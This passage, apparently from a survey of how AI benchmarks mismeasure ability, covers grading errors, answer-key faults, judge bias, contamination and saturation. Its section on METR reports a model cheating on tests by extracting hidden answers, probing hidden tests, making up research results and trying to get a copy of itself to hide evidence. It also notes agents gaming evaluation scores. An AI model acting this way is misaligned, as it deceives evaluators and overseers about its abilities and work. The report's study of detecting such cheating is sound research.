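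To check that the bend wasn't an accident of these tasks, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures they used. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from the combined results.

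The correction matters most for six models from roughly the period of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes. METR had put these six models' horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons fall outside its 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models in the data, the straight and bent versions of the curve are nearly the same. The flat stretch is therefore a reason to doubt estimates of how fast AI improved a few years ago, but it has little bearing on whether an agent can now do a day's work.

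Nguyen and Fithian also plotted ability, α, without converting it into minutes. After they adjusted the scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. METR's straight line uses an agent's results on tasks of every length, so a short flat stretch has only a limited effect on it. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of relative ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are misleading.

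This also helps with an objection from Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature everywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI ability has units known to be equal in this way. Without them, Lewis argues, nobody can say whether AI as such is "improving exponentially". The two scales in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis illustrate the problem. Ability in their formula corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the horizon, so when the horizon grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, ability rises in a nearly straight line. The objection doesn't rule out the narrower claim that the time people need for the tasks agents can do has been doubling. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that claim, and they point out that the models' release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the method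 can't have produced the trend by itself.

### Other tasks, and longer ones

A horizon is useful only where the time a task takes people predicts whether AI succeeds, and how well it does so varies by field. Nguyen and Fithian find the prediction strong for METR's software tasks as a whole. But when METR tried the method on questions about videos, it found only a weak relationship, and Mertens and colleagues later found the same for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. In these cases, human time may depend on things that hardly affect a model, such as having to watch a long recording or type a long document.

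METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, and it included open-ended tasks in its November update partly to address this. Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that developers' records of their own work imply far shorter time horizons than METR's benchmark does.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian warned that f might not stay straight beyond the 30 hours or so that METR's tasks then covered. If month-long projects are hardly harder for AI than week-long ones, perhaps because they repeat the same kinds of steps, a small improvement could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty instead rises steeply after a week, the horizon could stall while agents keep improving. METR's November suite extends into this range. The doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the pace on the older tasks, so there is no sign of a sharp bend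 so far. However, only the best agents have reached the longer tasks, and the human times there are the least certain on the scale.

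## Faulty questions, faulty grading and models that cheat

A score is a poor measure of ability if the questions have no right answers or the grader can't recognize them. A question may be ambiguous, or the answer key may be wrong. A grader may reject good work, for example if it checks only for digits and marks the correct answer "sixteen bags" wrong. It may also accept bad work, such as a fix to calendar code that fails in leap years, if no test covers a leap year.

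### How grading errors change a score

Suppose a model really solves a share p of the items. The grader wrongly rejects a share n of the good answers and wrongly accepts a share f of the bad ones. The reported score is then

observed = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f.

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a model that solves 30% of problems scores 34%, because the grader passes 27 of every 30 correct answers and 7 of every 70 wrong ones. A model that solves 90% scores 82%. The errors raise the weaker model's score and lower the stronger one's, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to 48. A perfect model scores only 90%, so progress seems to stop there.

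Anyone who knows n and f can recover the true rate:

p = (observed − f)/(1 − n − f).

Here, (34 − 10)/80 recovers the 30%. But the correction requires measuring the error rates by checking a sample of graded answers, and it is fair only if those rates are the same for every model. A model that finds ways to pass without doing the work has a much higher f than one that does the work, and this difference can change the ranking as well as the scores.

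### Mistakes in the answer key

Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 5,700 of MMLU's 14,042 questions by hand, covering all 57 subjects, for *Are We Done with MMLU?*. They estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain an error, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. The virology errors hardly affect the total score, but they make a separate virology score almost worthless. If a model with perfect knowledge lost a point on every faulty question, it would score about 93.5% on MMLU. The leading models are already close to that, so they may have little left to gain.

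Humanity's Last Exam is more prone to such errors because its filter tends to keep questions whose stored answer is wrong. If 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had a wrong stored answer and all of these passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that it used one of its own agents together with independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the exam's answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. For example, the exam's answer for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 is oganesson, but this is an artificial element that may not be a gas, and scientists have made only five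 atoms of it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

The exam's organizers reported lower figures in the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They acknowledge they had not expected reviewers to verify every solution in full. After release, they paid people to report errors, had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions, and revised the exam as they went. They finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the stored answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the estimate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

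Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30% may therefore come from the rule for settling disagreements. Having several reviewers helped, because sometimes only one knew of the decades-old paper that justified an answer. But the organizers also consulted the people who wrote the disputed questions, which may have lowered the rate because they are likely to defend their own answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions. They found 668 sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the exam, but they aren't all known to be faulty. Some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. Many of the uncertain questions come from subjects such as engineering and the humanities,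 where the team often couldn't establish whether an answer was right.

The repairs raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions where the wording or the stored answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Its calibration error on these questions, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 points to 28, so some of the model's apparent overconfidence came from mistakes in the answer key. Seven of the tested models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the full exam, with no change in their order.

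These gains may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues had models attempt each question several times and flagged questions as possibly faulty when the models' answers disagreed with the stored answer. Human experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to notice errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them.

If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, an expert who knew everything would score about 85%. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the model would have to give many of the key's wrong answers. The organizers plan a regularly updated version of the exam for when models approach this limit.

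### Tests that reject correct repairs

Programming benchmarks use hidden tests instead of an answer key, and the tests can be wrong too. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, so the full number could be higher.

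In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool recognize type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. For example, the developers of one mathematics library had fixed three bugs in a single change. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

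If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 later reached 95.5%, so it must have passed about 60 of them. Some may be easier than the reviewers thought, and a model can sometimes guess the name that a test requires or remember the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned the setting the hidden tests required. Tests that require unstated details therefore give an advantage to models that have seen the solution.

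Later in 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken.

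The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Such tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so the audit alone doesn't show whether the reported 80.3% is too high or too low. Even if the best model passed every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach that score.

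OpenAI has a commercial interest here, since a competitor's model held the top score on both benchmarks. But independent researchers had already found faults in SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that incorrect repairs could pass in 5.2% of its tasks, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues looked for such faults in ten popular benchmarks, using their July 2025 Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It checks whether completing a task depends on the ability being tested (task validity) and whether the grader correctly detects completion (outcome validity). Seven benchmarks violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how results were reported, and eight had design weaknesses that went unacknowledged.

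τ-bench, which tests agents on airline and retail customer service, can pass an agent that does nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that always returns one scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

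Agents could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of them, because they could alter the tests that graded their work. KernelBench, which covers programs for graphics processors, overstated the share that were correct by about 31 percentage points. It tested each program on many random numbers but always arranged them in the same way, so programs that worked only for that arrangement passed. The original OSWorld gave scores that were too low because it relied on real websites that had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

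The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are scores an agent could get without doing the tasks, and they don't measure how much published scores were inflated. An ordinary agent tries to help the airline customer and benefits from the loophole only if it gives up. Still, testing an empty agent takes very little effort, and if it scores 38%, a real agent's score of 40% is weak evidence that it can handle customer service. The checklist also recommends running a program that carries out the correct solution, to show that each task is possible and that the grader accepts the solution.

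### Language models as graders

Code can't easily judge whether an essay is persuasive or an email suits the situation, so testers often use a language model to grade such work. How much its errors can distort the score depends on what it has to decide. In Humanity's Last Exam, it only compares a short answer with the stored one. In OSWorld 2.0, a model decides 11.5% of the total score, so even if it were wrong about a fifth of that, the score would be off by little more than two percentage points. When a model grades a test that consists entirely of open-ended writing, its errors can affect the whole score.

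The usual way to check a model that grades answers is to have people grade the same answers and see how often the model agrees with them. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a study in which model judges agreed with specialists only about two thirds of the time on tasks that require expert knowledge. When a judge has to choose between two answers, choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

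Good agreement can also hide a difference in strictness. Suppose a teacher gives three essays 6, 7 and 8 points, and a model gives them 5, 6 and 7. Both rank the essays in the same order, but if the pass mark is 6, the model fails an essay that the teacher would pass. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which model graders gave essays lower marks than people did and penalized small errors that people overlooked.

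Researchers measure a judge's biases by changing something that shouldn't matter. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave judges pairs of answers of which one was known to be better. They then swapped the order, padded one answer with extra words or added a fake citation, and looked at how many verdicts changed. Since a judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice, they subtracted those changes:

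bias = share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition − share that stay the same after the change.

If a judge gives the same verdict 97% of the time when a comparison is repeated and 85% of the time when the order of the answers is swapped, its bias is 12 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased only if this figure was clearly above five points.

The order of the answers, a well-known source of bias in older judges, hardly affected the five language models from 2026. But padding the better answer still biased all five, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Earlier research mostly found that judges favour long answers, but the newer judges seem to mark them down, which is just as unfair if the padding leaves the content unchanged. However, in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred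 concise ones.

A judge model's preference for its own writing is a bigger problem for benchmarks, because it can change the ranking. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the typical size of this bias at 10% to 25%, though *Judging the Judges* found that preferences varied and did not always favour a judge's own model family. Using judges from several developers reduces the risk. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of the remaining position bias but doubles the number of judgments needed.

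Cheaper judges could bring some of these problems back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models and gave more consistent verdicts, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Testers therefore need to check even a consistent judge on the kind of answers it will grade.

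### The model that METR couldn't measure

A capable agent may also look for flaws in a test. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

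METR normally counts such runs as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made an enormous difference to the 50% time horizon.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes about those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done them honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would do as well on them as on similar tasks |
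| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have done all of them honestly |

Any of these assumptions may be wrong. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. Without cheating, it might have solved anywhere from 30% to 70% of the tasks, and a better formula can't narrow that range because nobody saw the agent attempt the other four honestly.

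Leaving out the four runs can bias the estimate, because it removes the tasks on which the agent cheated, and these may well be the hardest. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon of this length. Counting the runs as successes pushes the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The figure of 11.3 hours is a cautious minimum only if METR caught every case of cheating, since undetected cheating still counts as success. A minimum is also of limited use to anyone who wants to know whether a model is dangerously capable.

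Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This judgment is reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers, which an outside test is supposed to check. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

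Running the tasks again with the shortcuts closed would help, as long as the model didn't find new ones. Clearer instructions might help too. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, and the experience with Terminal-Bench also suggests this. The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results.

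### How testers catch cheating

One remedy is to deny the agent access to the data used for scoring. Zhong and colleagues saw the need for this in a trial where they gave an agent the original research code and data for 12 scientific machine-learning tasks. In five tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation severely, for instance by reporting results for only a favourable part of the data or changing how the score was calculated. Some of this may have been unintentional, because research code often doesn't make clear which data are for testing or how to compute the official score.

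For the main study, Zhong and colleagues cleaned up the tasks, hid the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring. Another agent then read the records of each run for signs of misconduct and found none. To check this auditor, they had three different agents re-examine half of the runs, and people looked at a sample. The auditors also recognized every known case of cheating from the trial. This is good evidence that the precautions worked as a group, though it doesn't show which mattered most. The auditors may still miss new kinds of cheating.

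Reading transcripts has the advantage that it can show how an agent got its result. But suspicious behaviour doesn't always affect the score, and a score can mislead without any suspicious behaviour. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore look for evidence of three things: the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a hidden file but the contents play no part in its answer, the score stands. They measure the damage as

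G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it.

Shao and colleagues applied this audit to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They found shortcuts and signs of their use in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of tasks in AutoLab. When they compared scores with and without the shortcut, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the shortcut accounted for the entire score. They could make this comparison only where a second score was available, so the results don't show how inflated the benchmarks are on average.

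Some cases are debatable, because whether a shortcut invalidates a score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. One AutoLab task calls for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted the best published solution, with 60 comparisons, and got full marks with no sign of having searched for one. It hadn't broken into anything, and an employer who needed a sorting network would be happy with the result. But the result is no evidence that the agent could discover a better network, which is what Shao and colleagues think the task tests.

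The audit uses a language model to judge each case, so it needs the same checks as any other model grader, and it can detect only what the records show. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI had noticed and shared similar incidents, but in some of those incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR warns that if future models show much less of this behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. METR also supports OpenAI's practice of not training models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, because such training could teach them to leave out what auditors need to see.

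## Test questions in training data, and tests that have become too easy

A model's training data may include benchmark questions, because much of that data comes from the internet, where most benchmarks can also be found. A correct answer to such a question may show only that the model memorized the answer.

Training data are contaminated when they include test questions or close copies of them. For example, a test may have a problem about a bakery that bakes 150 rolls, sells seven bags of six and gives away 12. The training data may contain this exact problem with its answer, or a paraphrase in which a florist has 150 tulips, sells seven bunches of six and gives away 12. A developer can also train a model on thousands of new word problems written in the style of the test, or train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. These two practices are not contamination,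 but they can also raise the score more than they improve the model's ability.

### How much a leaked test can add

Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the problems on a test and has memorized the answers to 20% of them. It gets the memorized fifth right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. With a memorized share m and a true rate p, the score is

observed = m + (1 − m)p.

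The gain is m(1 − p), so it is larger for weaker models. A model with a true rate of 30% would score 44%, while one with a true rate of 90% would score 92%. The formula assumes that the memorized problems are as hard as the others. If a model with a true rate of 60% had memorized only problems it could solve anyway, it would still score 60%.

Models don't memorize everything in their training data. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could know only from training. Singh trained two copies of each of two fairly small models, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other had not. The training repeated each fact 64 times, yet accuracy rose only from about 25%, the rate for guessing, to between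 28% and 36%. The gains of 3.2 to 10.7 points largely survived when Singh reworded the tasks. Testers couldn't use these figures to correct other models' scores, because the gains depend on the models Singh chose and on settings that weakened the effect of the extra training. But the experiment shows that testers can't tell how much a question's presence in the training data raised a score just by finding it there.

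### Searching the training data for copies

Developers usually check for contamination by comparing training data with test questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Many checks look only for identical wording, such as 13 words in a row, and would miss the florist problem.

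Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for paraphrases of test questions in the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the general text and all of the data from later training stages. A language model then judged whether learning to solve a training item would be enough to solve the test item. They found such a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test based on the programming contest site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, which the Olmo team has since removed.

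Some of these duplicates are hard to call leaks. One MBPP exercise, flattening a nested list, is standard for beginners. A model that learned to program from such exercises has learned the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its score rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen in any form. When only four training items in 10,000 were duplicates, about the rate they estimated for real training data, the gain was still 10 to 11 points. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related test of detective puzzles, but it scored close to chance there, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect. The model seems to have become better at MuSR without becoming much better at reasoning. Training on reworded test questions can therefore have the same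 effect on scores as practice on similar tasks.

### Making a model recite the test

The developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to check for test questions by prompting the models. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task trying to get details of the task from three other models. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the original fix when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the project's code verbatim, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix. The same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

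*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four Chinese base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test, in order, including their answers and a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% and 1%, respectively.

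The paper then counted every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorized. In the example with a true rate of 60%, the correction would give 48%. The paper's figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K problems it did not recite, compared with 92% of those it did. Unless it had also memorized problems it didn't recite, the leak added only a few points to its GSM8K score. The evidence that the test leaked is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

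Agents have also shown signs of recalling hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to harmonize a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check that each voice stays within a set range, but the instructions don't give the ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges. A model could guess these from general knowledge of choral music, so one case proves little. But K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 still followed the hidden rule, which is hard to explain as a guess.

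### Altered tests and newer questions

If testers alter a test so that memory no longer helps, the drop in score may show how much memory contributed. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. It renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and reworded the bug reports, but kept the same bugs and behaviour. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points for four models. GPT-5.4 mini's share fell from 46.8% to 35.6%.

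Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the bug reports made almost no difference by itself. The models seem to have benefited more from knowing the projects than from remembering the wording of the questions. A human programmer who had worked on those projects for years would have a similar advantage, and that advantage is useful to an employer who uses the same software.

The new names may also make the code harder to understand. One example turns "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite", although the code has nothing to do with ledgers. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini, and its score stayed at 17.3%, or 19 solved tasks. With so few solved, a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden some of the new names' effect.

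Changing a benchmark's tasks can reveal whether models were trained towards it. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and altered tasks, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. However, the altered tasks may be harder, and the comparison included no model known not to have been trained on similar tasks.

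Another method compares items from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions about events settled before their cutoff. The models' ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with their ranking on the 94 clean ones. Forecasting questions are an extreme case, because ordinary news reports reveal the answers.

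In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources published after their training cutoff as on questions from earlier sources. This suggests that leaked questions contributed little to their scores, but GPT-5.4 had only three post-cutoff questions. The newest models always have the fewest post-cutoff questions, and new questions may also be easier or harder than old ones, which could skew the comparison.

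### Choosing between versions, and Hardt's argument

Picking the best of several model versions by test score raises the reported score, even if no test item has entered the training data and the model's ability has not improved. If a developer tests 20 versions on the same 100 items, and each has a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone will spread the scores by about five points either way, and the best version will score about 69% on average. With 1,000 items, it would score about 63%. The real effect is smaller, because versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes.

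Statisticians expected repeated use to ruin public tests. If developers choose all their models before seeing any scores, the errors in the scores grow only slowly with the number of models. The guarantees of accuracy become much weaker if each new model depends on earlier scores. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that it is easier to keep track of the best model than to estimate every score accurately. For example, a leaderboard can publish a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so that developers can't learn from small, lucky changes.

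Even without such rules, reusing a test set did less damage in practice than expected. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial harm in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where participants repeatedly checked their models against one test set and the organizers decided the final ranking on another.

Rankings hold up better than scores, so Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that they are benchmarks' main contribution to science. Researchers retrained the main image-recognition models of the 2010s from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images deliberately made to resemble ImageNet in little but size, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If repeated use of a test raises two models' scores from 65% and 60% to 69% and 64%, both scores are too high, but the better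 model still leads. If the weaker model instead gains ten points because its developer tried many more versions, it takes the lead.

The image models had all learned from the same training set. Language models learn from different and mostly secret data, so, in Hardt's words, a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test." Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it, but outsiders can do this only if the developer allows further training. Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable, because adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones. No ranking is reliable if the gaps between models' scores are smaller than the random error.

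### Private, new and revised tests

Benchmark creators can guard against contamination by keeping items private. Private items are hard for outsiders to check, and they are expensive because experts have to write them specially. Creators who publish their items can put them behind a password or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. Both measures rely on developers' cooperation. Even private items can be based on public material. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that in fields such as law and clinical genomics, experts must document the right answer publicly before a test can use it.

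A second defence is to keep writing new items. LiveBench adds questions every month, and *JFinBench* (2026) uses the latest Japanese financial certification exams. But the supply of new items is limited, as with the 110 recent tasks that Chen and colleagues used. Scores from different months are also hard to compare. If one model scores 70% in March and another scores 75% on new questions in June, the June questions may just have been easier. Testers can check by running the first model on the June questions, if it is still available.

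Revising a test also makes its old and new scores hard to compare. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. They ran 19 agents on both versions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places, and the two weakest agents scored lower on 2.1. Scores on the two versions therefore don't belong in the same table. A test can also change without being revised. In 43% of the repaired tasks, something outside the test, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the test's release.

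Testers can preserve some comparability by reporting scores on both the original and revised versions of a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one score for the original 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and another for 51 hard tasks from the revised release. At least two of five model families failed each hard task, so scores on these tasks are lower by design. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

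### When a test no longer separates the best models

A test is saturated when the top scores are so close together, or so near the maximum, that it no longer separates the best models. In November 2026, *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* listed eight models with scores between 84.3% and 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The test has 89 tasks, so the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is about five tasks. If the answer key contains mistakes, the highest achievable score may be below 100%. METR had a related problem measuring time horizons when its suite no longer had tasks long enough to test the best agents.

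Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, using 14 properties such as age, size and who wrote the items. They compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n items:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²), where SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n).

SE is their allowance for random error, and S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE. They called a benchmark highly saturated if S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 met this threshold.

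The result depends heavily on the use of √n. The usual formula for random error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose a test has 400 items and the scores are 90% and 85%. With their formula, SE is 10.4 points and S is 0.79, so the test counts as highly saturated. With the usual formula, SE is 2.3 points and S is 0.01. When they checked the effect of switching to the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category. The "nearly half" figure is therefore much less certain than the order.

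Larger tests were also less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula, since a larger n makes S smaller for the same gap. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the two groups differed in age overall, so the effect of expertise is hard to isolate.

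Keeping benchmarks private made no detectable difference to how quickly they saturated, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Private tests might also saturate just as quickly because, although secrecy keeps models from memorizing the answers, models can still get better at the task and developers can still train them on similar ones. The hardest tier of FrontierMath is mostly private, yet the best models have nearly solved it. Fresh questions have the same limitation. GPT-6 Astra scored about 97% on *JFinBench*, which uses them.

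Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because it may mean models have mastered the task. A score of 97% is better evidence of mastery if the test items were private than if they had been on the internet for years, but in either case the test can no longer show which of the best models is better.

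## Whether a test shows the most a model can do

Testers try to bring out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, by choosing a prompt, tools, a budget and sometimes extra training. They may choose badly, so even repeated failures show only that the model didn't solve the problem under the test conditions. If the model solves a hard problem once without cheating, it can solve it at least some of the time, provided the answer was hard to guess and not in the training data.

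*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test configuration unless it includes a description of how the testers elicited those abilities. Leaving this out does the most harm when people rely on a model being unable to do something, such as break into a bank's network.

### How a capable model can fail

An agent that could add up the travel costs in 300 receipts under good conditions may still score zero for reasons that have little to do with bookkeeping. The prompt may not mention that the total should be in euros. The scaffold may drop the early receipts from the agent's memory or give it no calculator. The agent may reach its limit of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, at receipt 250. It may make a mistake that it would have avoided on a second attempt, refuse because the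 receipts contain personal data, or never see them because the file server has crashed.

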